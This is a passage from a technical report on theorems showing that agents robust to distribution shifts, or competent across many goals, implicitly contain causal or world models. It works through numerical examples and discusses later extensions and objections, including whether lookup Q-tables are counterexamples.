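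Richens and Everitt represent a domain shift as an intervention on the environment's variables. They mainly use *local interventions*, which change a variable's value by a rule that ignores all the other variables. Examples are setting it to a constant, adding 1 to it or flipping a bit. A rule such as "make Y a copy of X" isn't local. If Y already influenced X, this rule would create a loop, so we couldn't tell whether it made sense without already knowing the arrows we want to find. A *mixture* of local interventions applies one at random, with given probabilities.

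### What the theorem states

Suppose we know which policy the agent would follow under every mixture of local interventions. Suppose also that its regret, measured in expected utility in the shifted environment, is never more than δ. Then, for almost all tasks that meet the assumptions below, we can compute an approximate causal model of the variables upstream of utility.

Every probability in this model is within some error of the true one. For small δ, the error grows in proportion to δ, and it is zero when δ is zero. Optimal policies therefore reveal all the arrows and probabilities exactly. If the policies are less than optimal, the model may lack some arrows for weak influences.

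The observer has to know what the variables are and how utility depends on its parents, but doesn't need to see any variable's value. The agent may not see them all either, so its policies can reveal how two variables are related even if neither the agent nor the observer sees their values.

"Almost all" excludes a set of tasks that has zero volume, as in the earlier results on Q-values. In one such task, a variable affects only the spread of a second variable, and utility depends only on the second variable's average. Changing the first variable then never changes the best decision, so the agent's policies contain no information about it.

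Richens and Everitt also prove a converse. Anyone with the causal model can compute the best policy for each of these shifts, and for any other utility function that depends on the same variables. If the model is slightly wrong, the policy's regret is at most proportional to the error. So a set of low-regret policies for all the shifts contains essentially the same information as an approximate causal model.

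### What the assumptions exclude

The agent receives a description of the shift as an input and chooses its policy accordingly. Richens and Everitt compare the agent to a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a certain treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't experiment on the patients to learn its effects. The assumption that the agent is told about the shift excludes agents that have to discover what has changed. It also excludes a Q-table learned in a single environment, which has no such input.

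The shifts must include all mixtures of local interventions on all the environment's variables, so handling only a few familiar changes isn't enough. The agent must also cope with losing some of its observations. The theorem doesn't require it to handle a new utility function, new variables or data from a biased selection of cases.

The best policy must differ between at least two possible distributions of the environment's variables. This condition, *domain dependence*, excludes tasks in which one policy is always best, such as reaching G in the four-state example when only p changes.

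Finally, the decision must not influence any environmental variable that affects utility. Diagnosis and weather forecasting meet this condition, because a diagnosis doesn't change which disease the patient has and a forecast doesn't change the weather. Most control tasks don't meet it, and neither do MDPs in which actions change the state. The 2024 theorem therefore doesn't cover the four-state example, MuZero's games or Brooks's robots.

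### Recovering the probability of a hidden bit

A small task shows how the recovery works. A hidden bit X is 1 with probability q = 0.8. The agent has to guess X without seeing it, and its utility is 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong. A shift sets X to 0 with probability λ and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The agent knows λ, and the observer doesn't know q.

After the shift, X is 1 with probability q(1−λ). The best guess is 1 as long as this is above one half:

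| λ | Probability that X is 1 | Best guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.72 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.48 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0 |

For larger λ the best guess remains 0. The exact point where it changes is

λ = 1 − 1/(2q) = 0.375

An observer who finds this point can reverse the formula and calculate that q = 1/(2 × 0.625) = 0.8.

The agent might be just a lookup table with the values of λ in the first column and the guesses in the third. The observer knows only that the guess changes somewhere between 0.3 and 0.4, which puts q between 0.714 and 0.833. If the table had a row for every hundredth of λ, the guess would change between 0.37 and 0.38, and q would be between 0.794 and 0.806. Neither table contains an estimate of q, but whoever filled in the rows correctly needed to know roughly what q was. The theorem assumes a correct guess for every λ,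 and those guesses together determine q exactly.

### From one switch to a whole network

The general proof repeats this step. The observer asks what the agent would do under some intervention of interest, then chooses a second intervention that fixes every variable so that a different decision is best. The observer knows the utility function, so they can easily find such an intervention and calculate how much better the other decision is under it. The observer then mixes the two interventions in varying proportions until the agent's decision changes.

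At that point the two decisions are equally good, so the unknown advantage of one decision under the first intervention must equal the known advantage of the other under the second, when each is weighted by its intervention's share of the mixture. In the hidden-bit task, guessing 0 is better by 1 when X is certainly 0. At the switch, this case has weight 0.375 and the unshifted environment has weight 0.625. Guessing 1 must therefore be better by 0.375/0.625 = 0.6 in the unshifted environment, which is the difference between 0.8 and 0.2.

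The observer needs more than one variable to find arrows. Suppose another hidden bit, Y, influences X. Y is 1 two thirds of the time, and X is 1 with probability 0.9 if Y is 1 and 0.6 if Y is 0. Overall, X is still 1 with probability 0.8.

| Intervention on Y | Value of λ where the guess changes | Implied probability that X is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.375 | 0.8 |
| Set Y to 1 | 0.444 | 0.9 |
| Set Y to 0 | 0.167 | 0.6 |

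The last two rows differ, so Y influences X. The observer can also work out that Y is 1 two thirds of the time, because only that weighting of 0.9 and 0.6 gives an average of 0.8. The proof works backwards through the network in the same way. It starts with the variables that directly affect utility and uses each probability table it finds to calculate the tables further upstream. Where a variable matters only because the agent observes it, the proof uses a similar procedure that starts from the observation.

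The agent could not have given these answers if it had known only how often X and Y occur together. Another environment could have the same frequencies but have X influence Y instead. Setting Y to 0 there would leave the probability that X is 1 at 0.8, and the best guess at λ = 0.3 would be 1 instead of 0. An agent that assumed this wrong direction in the original environment would guess 1 and be right 42% of the time instead of 58%.

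Data on X and Y from the unshifted environment can't determine which causal direction is right. So without interventions or further assumptions, no training method can guarantee low regret in both environments. Richens and Everitt conclude that learning to adapt to new domains includes a hidden causal discovery problem.

### How regret blurs the model

An agent with some regret may change its guess too early or too late. In the hidden-bit task, guessing 1 is better than guessing 0 by 0.6 − 1.6λ. If δ is 0.05, the agent may make either guess when this difference is between −0.05 and 0.05, so it may switch anywhere from about λ = 0.344 to λ = 0.406. The observer's estimate of q will then be between 0.762 and 0.842. In general the estimate lies between q/(1+δ) and q/(1−δ), so for small δ the error is at most about qδ, which is 0.8δ in this task.

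The agent may also switch back and forth within this range. If it does, the observer can try random values of λ and count how often the agent guesses 1. With enough tries, the share of 1s will still be between 0.344 and 0.406.

Errors can be much larger for variables further upstream. Suppose the observer estimates all three probabilities in the last table from an agent with δ = 0.05. Each estimate is off by less than 0.05. But the observer finds the probability of Y by dividing one small difference between these estimates by another, so the result may be anywhere from 0.41 to 0.95, when the true value is 0.67. If δ is 0.005, the range shrinks to 0.64–0.69. The error becomes proportional to δ once δ is small enough, but an agent may have to be very close to optimal before the observer can learn much about remote causes from the model.

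Regret also limits which arrows the observer can find. If Y changed the probability of X only from 0.80 to 0.82, a δ of 0.05 could easily hide the difference. The proof's procedure adds an arrow only when the possible ranges for the two probabilities don't overlap, so it may miss weak influences, but it never adds an arrow that isn't in the true network.

### The synthetic experiment

Richens and Everitt tested the procedure on 1,000 environments. Each had two hidden bits, one of which influenced the other, and an agent with two possible decisions. They chose the direction of influence, the probabilities and the utilities at random. The procedure could intervene on the hidden bits but could observe only the agent's decision.

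The paper describes a real situation with the same structure. Two diseases can't be observed directly, but each has a cure. A doctor decides whether to give patients pain relief, which helps more with some combinations of the diseases than others. An observer who cured one disease at a time and watched how the doctor's decisions changed could work out how common the diseases are and whether one causes the other.

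The procedure still worked when regret was fairly large. With a regret bound of 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions before any shift, it found the right direction of influence in about 90% of the environments, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. In the hidden-bit task, a 30% bound would be 0.18, so the estimate of q could be anywhere between 0.68 and 0.98. The errors also seemed to grow less than proportionally with regret.

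However, the agents in this experiment hadn't learned anything. Richens and Everitt calculated the best decision from the true environment, and wherever the worse decision was within the regret bound, the simulated agent chose between the two at random. The experiment therefore tests the extraction procedure, not whether trained agents contain causal models. Errors from random choices also tend to cancel out over many queries, so an agent that consistently switched too early would probably yield a worse model. The procedure also had only one arrow to find, because the environment had only two variables.

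### When decisions affect the environment

Richens and Everitt expected the theorem to hold also for agents whose decisions affect their environment, because they had excluded such agents mainly to simplify the proofs. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) proved an extension to these cases in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, where "mediation" means that the decision affects utility through the environment. In *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents*, Ceriscioli (2026) considers the original restriction severe because many real applications of AI involve mediation.

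Their standard example is a controller for a garden sprinkler. The controller knows the month, which affects the chance of rain. Both rain and the sprinkler make the grass wet. The controller gains utility if the grass is wet and loses some if it uses the sprinkler, so its decision affects its utility partly through the grass.

A workshop paper from the same project, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025), gives a smaller numerical example. The agent's decision, 0 or 1, influences a bit B, which may influence a bit A. The agent earns 1 if its decision matches A. The observer first sets B to 0, and the agent chooses 0. The observer then mixes this intervention with one that sets A to 1. The agent's choice changes when the first intervention has weight 5/7. At that weight, A is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so A must be 0 with probability 0.7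 when B is 0, because 5/7 × 0.7 is one half. Setting B to 1 gives a different probability for A, which shows that B influences A.

The calculation is the same as for the hidden bit, because setting B from outside removes the decision's effect on B.

For the same reason, the observer cannot learn from the calculation how the decision affects B. The workshop paper's algorithm requires this as an input, so the observer has to supply the probability table of every variable the decision directly affects, and all the arrows among the decision, its parents, its direct effects and the other parents of those effects. In the sprinkler example, these are all the variables, so the observer would have to know the whole diagram beforehand, including how rain and the sprinkler wet the grass, and could learn only the probabilities of the months and of rain in each month.

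If we draw a single decision in state A of the four-state example as a diagram, the next state is a direct effect of the decision. The observer would then have to give the algorithm the probability p, since the algorithm would not recover it. The extension is therefore better for finding how the environment works apart from the agent than for finding what the agent's own actions do.

Ceriscioli and Mohan also apply their results to several agents in the same environment, and to *partially observable Markov decision processes* (POMDPs), in which an agent makes a sequence of decisions without fully seeing the state. They give conditions under which one adaptable agent is enough to recover the full causal model and work out the best policies for the others. In AIhub's interview *Causal models for decision systems* (2026), Ceriscioli suggests that a model extracted from a well-trained rover could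 speed up the training of a drone in the same place. No one can do this on a realistic scale yet, and Ceriscioli says the present algorithm serves mainly as part of a proof.

### How broad the shifts have to be

The most common objection to the 2024 theorem is that it requires too much of the agent. The LessWrong post *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* points out that mixtures of local interventions can give a variable any distribution. Real agents resemble the theorem's agent less as the set of shifts gets broader.

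If one of these shifts fixes the distribution of every variable, its description contains everything the agent needs, so the agent can respond well without knowing anything about the original environment. A shift tests the agent's knowledge of the original environment only if it leaves part of that environment unchanged, as when X keeps its original value with probability 1−λ.

Richens and Everitt acknowledge that requiring such a broad set of shifts is a limitation. They expect that an agent that can handle a smaller set would still reveal some causal knowledge, though less than the full network. They don't prove this, but the hidden bit example supports it. If the agent can handle only λ = 0 and λ = 0.1, and guesses 1 both times, the observer learns that q is at least 0.556. If it can handle every λ but no interventions on Y, the observer learns q exactly but nothing about Y.

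The post also disputes the paper's claim that hiding an observation from the agent is a local intervention. Setting a patient's temperature to a constant would hide the real temperature from a doctor, but it would also change everything else that the temperature affects. The proof relies on hiding observations, so it is clearer to treat handling hidden observations as a separate requirement for the agent.

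Another objection is that real agents don't receive a description of the shift. They have to notice changes through their senses, which are part of the environment. Richens and Everitt answer that adapting to an unknown shift is strictly harder. An agent that succeeds without the description could also succeed with it, by ignoring it, so the theorem still applies.

This answer is valid, but it covers only agents that succeed. An agent that has to guess the hidden bit without observations or information about λ must use the same policy for every shift. If it always guesses 1, it will always be wrong when λ is 1. It can't meet a tight regret bound however well it knows q, so the theorem implies nothing about what the agent has learned.

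*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) considers agents in this position. Its agent keeps a joint belief about the current state and which shift has occurred, and updates that belief as it observes the environment. Ceriscioli hopes that describing agents this way will lead to a practical extraction algorithm.

The post's last objection is to the term "world model". The observer chooses the variables, and the procedure returns a causal network of those variables. If we questioned the same person first about sodium intake and blood pressure, and then about dietary habits and life expectancy, we would get two different networks. Neither has to resemble anything in the person's head. In this report's terms, the theorem establishes a recoverable model, but leaves open whether the agent has an explicit model or uses one.

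## The theorem on achieving many goals

The 2024 theorem leaves out agents whose actions change the state of their environment. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), the conference version of *General agents contain world models*, covers them, but its theorem keeps the environment fixed and varies the goals. The paper proves that anyone can compute an approximate transition kernel from the policy of an agent that does well enough at enough goals.

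Richens and colleagues compare their procedure, which finds the environment given the policy and the goals, with two older problems. Planning finds a policy given the environment and the goal, and inverse reinforcement learning finds the goal given the environment and the policy.

### Environments, goals and failure rates

The theorem assumes that every state can be reached from every other, that there are finitely many states and at least two actions, that transition probabilities stay the same over time, and that the agent always knows which state it is in. The four-state example meets these conditions.

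The theorem uses goals instead of rewards. As in the section on lookup tables, a goal combines sub-goals in sequence or as alternatives. Each sub-goal must be met now, at the next step, or eventually. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so the agent is not penalized for taking a long route.

The agent gets no second attempt at a "next" sub-goal. Suppose the goal is to eventually take x in A and then be in B at the next step. If the first x in A leads to C, the agent has failed, even if a later x leads to B. The best possible chance of success is therefore p.

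Richens and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to clean the kitchen and the living room in either order and then return to its charger. This *composite goal* has two alternative sequences of three sub-goals each, so its depth is 3.

The theorem concerns agents that never randomise and have a failure rate of at most δ on every composite goal up to depth n, meaning that their chance of success is at least 1−δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed half the time, this agent must succeed at least 45% of the time. The standard is relative, so it also applies to goals that even the best possible agent would rarely achieve. If the best possible chance is one in a thousand, the agent's chance must be at least 0.9 in a thousand.

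### The error bound

The theorem states that the policy of such an agent determines an estimate p̂ of every transition probability p, and that the error is at most

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1−p) / ((n−1)(1−δ)) )

With p = 0.7, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, this is √(0.42/90), or about 0.068.

A goal of depth 101 allows 50 tries of an action. If someone tried x in A 50 times and measured the fraction of tries that led to B, the standard deviation of that fraction would be √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50), or 0.065. The theorem's bound is the same quantity, made slightly larger by the failure rate. So the theorem guarantees an estimate about as accurate as one from 50 tries, although the observer never has to try the action.

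Even a very unreliable agent can reveal the kernel if the goals are deep enough. With δ = 0.99, the agent has to achieve only 1% of the best possible success, and the error bound is 0.068 at a depth of 9,001. For small δ and large n, Richens and colleagues also prove a sharper result, in which the error has one term proportional to δ/√n and another proportional to 1/n.

### Ten tries of one action

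To see how the proof works, suppose an observer wants to find p in the four-state example. The agent starts in G, where both actions lead to A. The observer gives it a composite goal with two options:

- Take x first. Then take x in A ten times, landing in B at most k times.
- Take y first. Then take x in A ten times, landing in B more than k times.

The first action doesn't affect where the agent goes, but it commits the agent to one of the options. The goal has depth 21, with one sub-goal for the first action and two for each try. Each option covers many sequences, because the landings in B can come in any order, and together the options cover all 1,024 possible sequences.

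After the first action, the agent has nothing left to decide. It takes x in A, returns to A with y, and repeats. The number X of landings in B follows a binomial distribution with ten trials and p = 0.7.

| k | Chance of at most k | Chance of more than k | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.150 | 0.850 | y |
| 6 | 0.350 | 0.650 | y |
| 7 | 0.617 | 0.383 | x |
| 8 | 0.851 | 0.149 | x |

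An optimal agent therefore switches from y to x between k = 6 and k = 7. An observer who sees this knows that the probability of six or fewer landings is below one half and that the probability of seven or fewer is above it. Both are true only if p is between 0.645 and 0.741. To prove the general bound, Richens and colleagues divide k at the switch by the number of tries, which here gives 7/10, the true p.

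A suboptimal agent may choose the worse option when the two chances are close. But at k = 7 the worse option has only 62% of the chance of the better one, so only an agent with a failure rate δ of at least 0.38 may choose it. An agent with δ = 0.1 has to switch in the same place as an optimal one. The observer doesn't know p, though, and has to allow for mistakes, which widens the range to 0.635–0.750.

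With 50 tries, the range shrinks to between about 0.68 and 0.71, so the general bound of 0.068 is quite loose for an agent this good.

Transitions that never happen are easier to identify. If the goal concerns landings in G, "more than k times" is impossible, because x in A never leads there. An agent with a failure rate below 1 cannot choose an impossible option over a possible one, so it will choose "at most k" even when k is 0, and the observer will correctly estimate the probability as 0.

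The observer can find the whole kernel by repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state. To find each probability, the observer needs only the agent's first actions on a short series of goals. Although the theorem assumes success on every goal up to depth n, the proof uses only the goals in these series.

### Why immediate goals are not enough

Richens and colleagues also prove that some optimal agents reveal nothing about any single transition probability. These agents, which they call *myopic*, pursue only goals of the form "be in one of these states at the next step".

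To act optimally, a myopic agent needs only a list of the best action for each state and each set of target states. In an environment where all actions have the same effects, every such list is optimal, whatever the transition probabilities are. The list therefore can't rule out any value of any single transition probability.

In the four-state example, a myopic agent in A that has to be in B next will take x whether p is 0.7 or 0.2, because y never leads to B. An observer can infer from this policy that x is at least as likely as y to lead to B, but if they know neither probability, they can't rule out any value for either one.

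The ninety-nine money offers in the first section also concerned a single step, but they revealed p because each offer compared p with a sum the observer knew, whereas a myopic goal only compares one unknown probability with another. Repeated tries also give the observer a known standard of comparison, because the chance of at most seven landings in ten depends on p in a known way. Even with one try, an agent that prefers "lands in B" to "doesn't land in B" shows that p is at least one half.

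### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions, where each action could lead to at most five states. They trained agents on records of 500 to 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each length, and estimated the kernel from the agents' choices.

In the simpler version, the agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures. In the four-state example, the agent might choose between landing in B ten times in a row and missing B k times in a row. The first has a probability of 0.7¹⁰, or 0.028. The second has a probability of 0.09 when k is 2 and 0.027 when k is 3. An optimal agent therefore chooses the misses when k is 2 and the landings when k is 3, which shows that p is between 0.698 and 0.755. The procedure would estimate it as 0.724.

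Agents with more training could handle deeper goals, and the models extracted from them were more accurate. Richens and colleagues measured the greatest depth n at which an agent's average failure rate stayed at a chosen level. The average error of the extracted model fell roughly in proportion to n^(−1/2), the same scaling as in the theorem's bound.

The theorem gave no guarantee for these agents, because each failed completely on some goals. In the four-state example, an agent that had tried x in A three times and landed in B each time might conclude that p is 1. It would then try for 100 landings in a row rather than a single miss, with almost no chance of success. Richens and colleagues conclude that the procedure can work even when an agent does well only on average.

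The paper's appendix shows that the agents in the experiment were planners, though the poster describes the experiment as applying the results to "real agents". Each agent learned an explicit model from its training data and used it to choose its actions. Given a choice between n successes in a row and m failures in a row, it compared pⁿ with (1−p)ᵐ, using its own estimate of p. The extraction procedure used only the agent's choices and recovered p by solving the same comparison in reverse.

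The experiment therefore shows that an observer can recover an explicit model from an agent's actions without looking inside the agent, but not that an agent trained without a model ends up with one. Letcher and colleagues' Reacher agent is better evidence for the latter, since it learned only Q-values, but the researchers needed access to those Q-values to extract its model.

How the agents chose their actions also helps explain why the procedure succeeded despite their failures. Richens and colleagues note that their theorem has a second version, for agents that do well according to their own beliefs. In this version, the procedure recovers what the agent believes about the environment, true or not. The agents in the experiment always chose the best option according to their own models, so they met the second version's condition even when they failed in the real environment.

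This may also be why very deep goals added little. Deeper goals reveal an agent's estimate more precisely, but they can't correct it. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, the average error fell from 0.066 with goals of depth 10 to 0.034 at depth 50, but only to 0.031 at depth 600. For agents trained on 500 steps, the error never fell below 0.155.

### Agents that randomise

Cifuentes extended the theorem to agents that choose their actions at random, as long as δ is below 1/2. An agent that flips a fair coin between the two options pursues the better one half the time, so it always achieves at least half of the best possible success. It therefore meets the bound at δ = 1/2, even though its choices carry no information about p.

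Below that limit, the agent must favour the better option whenever the two options differ enough. In the ten-try example with δ = 0.1, it must choose y at least 78% of the time when k is 6, and x at least 74% of the time when k is 7. The observer can still see the switch by checking which action is more likely.

Randomising makes the switch harder to locate. With δ = 0.3, an agent that never randomises must still choose x when k is 7, but one that randomises needs to choose it only 21% of the time, so the observer may find the switch in the wrong place. Cifuentes's error bound is therefore weaker, at 0.113 instead of 0.068 for p = 0.7, δ = 0.1 and 50 tries.

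### Agents that can't see the state

Cifuentes also extended the theorem to partially observable environments. Suppose all four states of the example look the same to the agent, so it never knows where it is. After its first action, it can choose between x and y at random. It will eventually have taken x in A ten times, and each time the chance of landing in B is still p. No other strategy has a better chance of success. The agent needs to know p to make the right first choice, but it may achieve the goal without knowing it has done so.

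An agent that can see the state would do just as well by wandering at random. The goals in the proof test whether the agent can judge which of two events is more likely, and they require no skill at finding a route. An agent could make all the right choices by calculating a binomial probability from p and then wandering. That calculation still requires accurate information about p, so the theorem holds. But these goals are deep because they require repeating one action many times, which is different from planning a long series of different steps.

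Cifuentes's extension to partially observable environments depends on stating the goals in terms of the true states, which the agent may be unable to see. If the goals referred only to observations and every state looked the same, an agent could be optimal without knowing anything about the transition kernel. Cifuentes leaves open how much of the kernel an observer could recover in less extreme cases.

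The result might also fail if delay were penalized. Wandering is optimal only because the agent has unlimited time. If slow success counted for less, the best possible score would depend on how quickly an agent could reach its goal without seeing the state, and the simple formula for the chance of success would no longer apply.

### Goals with only two sequences

The ten-try goal has 1,024 alternative sequences, and the number doubles with each extra try. Cifuentes proves that goals with only two sequences are enough, using runs of successes and failures like those in the experiment. For an agent that never randomises and has a failure rate below 1/2, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, which is faster than the 1/√n of the general bound. The agent also has to succeed at far fewer goals; the counts are in the section on lookup tables.

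These simpler goals require the agent to compare very small chances. In the example with ten landings in a row, the two options at k = 3 have chances of 0.028 and 0.027. An agent with δ = 0.1 may choose either, since they differ by less than 10%. With longer runs, the agent may have to compare events that happen less than once in a million attempts. In the original proof, the agent switches where both options have a chance of about one half.

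### How small failures add up

Failures tend to accumulate over long goals. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *World Models in Pieces* that no realistic agent can keep the same failure rate at every depth. Suppose an agent achieves some goal 99% as often as the best possible agent. If a longer goal requires it to do this 11 times, returning to the start each time, its success rate falls to 0.99¹¹, or just under 90%, of the best agent's. With 69 repetitions, it falls below half.

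They prove that an imperfect agent of this kind will exceed any failure rate below 1 if the goals are deep enough. The proof assumes that the agent's action depends only on the goal and the present state, and that the agent makes the same mistakes in every repetition. But an agent that takes the goal as an input could pursue a long goal differently from a short one.

This doesn't contradict the 2025 theorem, which applies at any depth where the failure rate is below 1. But it may limit how accurate a model the theorem can guarantee. If an agent loses 1% of its relative success with each sub-goal, 1−δ equals 0.99ⁿ. For p = 0.7, the bound falls to 0.11 at a depth of about 100 and rises after that.

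Lu and colleagues therefore examine one transition at a time. Their version requires the agent to do well only on goals whose best possible success depends on a single probability, so failures elsewhere don't matter. For p = 0.7, δ = 0.1 and 50 tries, their error bound is 0.039, compared with 0.068 for the original theorem. However, part of their bound depends only on δ and p, so it doesn't shrink with more tries. With 500 tries, the original bound is smaller, at 0.022 compared with 0.027.

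Their procedure needs the true probability or a good estimate of it, perhaps from a simulator, to decide which transitions qualify. It can therefore be used to check an agent in a known environment, but not to discover an unknown one. In a maze with 625 states, they placed a key and a door at transitions that passed the check, and the agent consistently fetched the key and opened the door. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed the check, the agent often got stuck in loops. As in the original experiment, the agents planned with models estimated from samples.

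### "No model-free path"

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents, because any agent that generalises to long sequences of goals must have learned a world model, however it was trained. They argue that this removes one of the main reasons for using model-free methods, which was to avoid the difficulty of learning a model. Developers might as well train agents to learn one explicitly and gain benefits such as planning and faster learning.

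The theorem doesn't rule out success by model-free methods, because "model-free" usually describes how an agent learns. If such a method produced an agent that met the theorem's conditions, an observer could recover a model from the agent's policy. Richens and colleagues rely on this possibility when they propose extracting models from capable model-free agents and using those models to check whether the agents' plans are safe.

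Extracting a large model would take many questions. With 20 states and 5 actions, the observer must estimate 2,000 probabilities. If the observer finds each switch by repeatedly halving the range of 50 tries, each probability takes about six questions, or 12,000 in all. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, the total is about 60 million. Richens and colleagues list more scalable procedures as future work.

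They also argue from the theorem that no agent can guarantee a low failure rate on deep goals in an environment too complex for anyone to learn an accurate model of it. An agent there would have to keep learning as it acts. This limit applies only to agents that must handle the full range of goals, so an agent with a narrower task might still do well.

Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their proof covers only fully observed environments, a limit that Cifuentes's extension partly addresses. They also acknowledge that the proof does not show that the agent uses the model or, in any deeper sense, knows what it contains. A central question in the dispute over Q-tables is what it means for an agent to "contain" a model in this way.

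The theorem also assumes a single environment, so the agent never has to work out which of several environments it is in. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* considers agents that have to do this. If two environments require different actions in the same state, an agent that is close enough to optimal in both must usually reach that state with different memories. Those memories might record only which environment the agent is in, which isn't enough to make the kernel recoverable. The paper proves that an observer can decode the local transition probabilities if the memory also contains enough information to predict the values of a suitable set of one-step test goals.

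Even a perfect transition kernel leaves out some of the causal knowledge that the 2024 theorem guarantees. If the state is two bits, like X and Y in the last section, the kernel gives the probability of each combination at the next step. These probabilities are all an agent needs to achieve any composite goal, but they almost never show which bit influences the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a new environment requires strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals in a familiar one.

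## Whether the Q-table refutes the theorems

The case against the theorems is strongest for a Q-table that is exactly optimal but doesn't determine the dynamics, such as the table for reaching G in the four-state example. An agent that follows this table has neither an explicit model nor a used model. No procedure could extract p from the table, because it is the same for every p.

Neither theorem states that every optimal agent has a model of its environment. The Q-table refutes that claim in all three senses of "model", but it leaves the theorems standing. Richens and colleagues prove something close to the opposite of the claim for myopic agents, which can be optimal without revealing any single transition probability.

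We can test the table against the 2025 theorem by treating it as a goal-conditioned policy that ignores its goal and always takes x. If the goal is to take y now, the table fails every time, although any agent that tries is certain to succeed. Its failure rate δ is therefore 1, which makes the theorem's error bound infinite.

The 2024 theorem doesn't cover a Q-table learned in a single environment. The table also isn't robust in the ordinary sense. If a shift swapped the effects of x and y, the agent would keep taking x in A and never leave, so it would never earn the reward.

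### A table that meets the conditions

Suppose the table has a row for every goal, including the ten-try goals about landing in B. If the agent never randomises and has a failure rate of at most 0.1, all 11 of these rows must match an optimal agent's, giving y for k ≤ 6 and x for k ≥ 7.

If p were 0.2, the switch would come between k = 1 and k = 2. An agent that still used the old rows would commit, at k = 4, to landing in B more than four times, which has a probability of 3%, when the alternative has a probability of 97%. No set of rows works in both environments, so a correct set has to contain information about p.

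The theorem concerns the mapping from goals and histories to actions, however a program produces it, so a table can't be an exception. This holds even though no row of the agent's table contains an estimate of p and the agent calculates nothing when it looks up an answer. A table for one reward is too narrow to meet the theorem's conditions, but a model can be recovered from any table that does meet them.

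A critic might answer that the theorem holds only because its conditions exclude the counterexamples. We can test this objection by dropping the conditions one at a time.

### Fewer goals

With only one goal, an observer can recover little of the model. By Harwood and colleagues' formula, the optimal policy for a single reward gives an observer 4 bits about the four-state environment. With a few goals, an observer may recover some transitions but not others. Lu and colleagues point out that success at a web task often depends on one step, such as logging in. An agent that is reliable at that step may model it accurately and everything else poorly.

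In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) keeps the broad range of goals but requires the agent to do well only on average. The agent may randomise and may fail completely at some goals. If its average regret over goals like the ten-try ones is low, the extracted model's average error is also low.

However, an agent can have low average regret and still be wrong about the transition that matters. Suppose an agent in the four-state example knows every other transition but acts as if p were 0.2 instead of 0.7. There are 32 transitions and 11 values of k, which makes 352 goals. The agent chooses the wrong option in only ten of them, so its average regret is 2.4%.

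Even the original theorem allows an agent to be ignorant of rare events. If a transition has a probability of 0.001, the error bound for a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 0.1 is 0.0047, which is larger than the probability itself. The agent could therefore meet the theorem's conditions while acting as if the transition never happened. Richens and colleagues accept this, and note that agents with longer goals or lower failure rates need finer models.

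### Goals without a commitment

The ten-try goals reveal p because the agent's first action commits it to one of two options. Without that first action, the goal would be to take x in A ten times and land in B either at most k times or more than k times. Every outcome satisfies this, so an agent could succeed without any information about p.

An agent's commitment is not always enough to infer the probability of an outcome. In what Nayebi calls a fair bet, the agent predicts whether an event will happen and succeeds if it is right. When p is 0.7, the best bet on a single try of x in A is that the agent will land in B. An agent that bets the other way more than 9% of the time will have a regret above 5%, so we can infer from low regret which outcome is more likely. But the best bet is the same when p is 0.9. Nayebi proves that two partially observable environments can have different probabilities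 but the same best choice in every possible fair bet.

The remedy is to let the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of success. The ninety-nine money offers worked this way. Given ten lotteries with chances evenly spaced from 0.05 to 0.95, an optimal agent prefers betting on B to seven of them, which gives an estimate of 0.7. By Nayebi's bound, the typical error with ten lotteries is at most 0.05 for an optimal agent and 0.15 for an agent with an average regret of 1%.

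### New environments demand more than new goals

The last section ended with the conclusion of Richens and colleagues that adapting to a new environment requires more causal knowledge than achieving new goals. The earlier example of two bits, where Y influences X, shows what this means for a table. Suppose some action gives the bits these probabilities at the next step:

| | Y = 1 | Y = 0 |
|---|---|---|
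| X = 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| X = 0 | 0.07 | 0.13 |

The kernel would be the same if X influenced Y instead, so a table could cover every composite goal without any information about the direction of influence.

But the direction matters if someone holds Y at 0. X is then 1 with probability 0.6 if Y influences X, and with probability 0.8 if X influences Y. An agent choosing between a bet on X = 1 and a lottery with a 70% chance of winning should take the lottery in the first case and bet on X in the second. So a table that covers every goal in the original environment may still fail after this shift.

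An agent that handles every shift for one task has the information it needs for other tasks, because a causal model is enough for any utility function over the same variables. But Richens and Everitt proved this only for decisions that don't change the environment, so neither paper shows that an agent that handles every shift must have an MDP's transition kernel.

Even a perfect kernel for the agent's own actions leaves some causal questions open. Suppose an agent can pull one of two levers, and each pays out half the time. The kernel gives both probabilities, but it doesn't determine whether the lever the agent didn't pull would have paid out that time. Nayebi proves that, in general, one can't infer such counterfactuals from success at the goals.

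### Learning each task afresh

A defender of the Q-learner can reply that it doesn't need a row for every goal, because it can relearn whenever the task changes. With enough experience it will become optimal for the new reward, and it only has to store one small table at a time.

This works for many goals. An agent that has to reach C eventually can wander, learn from its mistakes and still succeed with certainty. The method fails when the agent's first choice has to be right. In a ten-try goal, the agent commits before it has any experience of that goal, so a Q-learner whose table starts at all zeros can only guess.

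If the agent could attempt the same goal repeatedly, it would learn which first action succeeds more often. At k = 7, the two options succeed 62% and 38% of the time, so the agent would need about two dozen attempts at each to be 95% sure of favouring the better one. That takes about 480 tries of x in A and settles the answer for only one value of k. An agent that had counted where those 480 tries led would typically estimate p to within about 0.02, which is accurate enough to answer correctly for every k.

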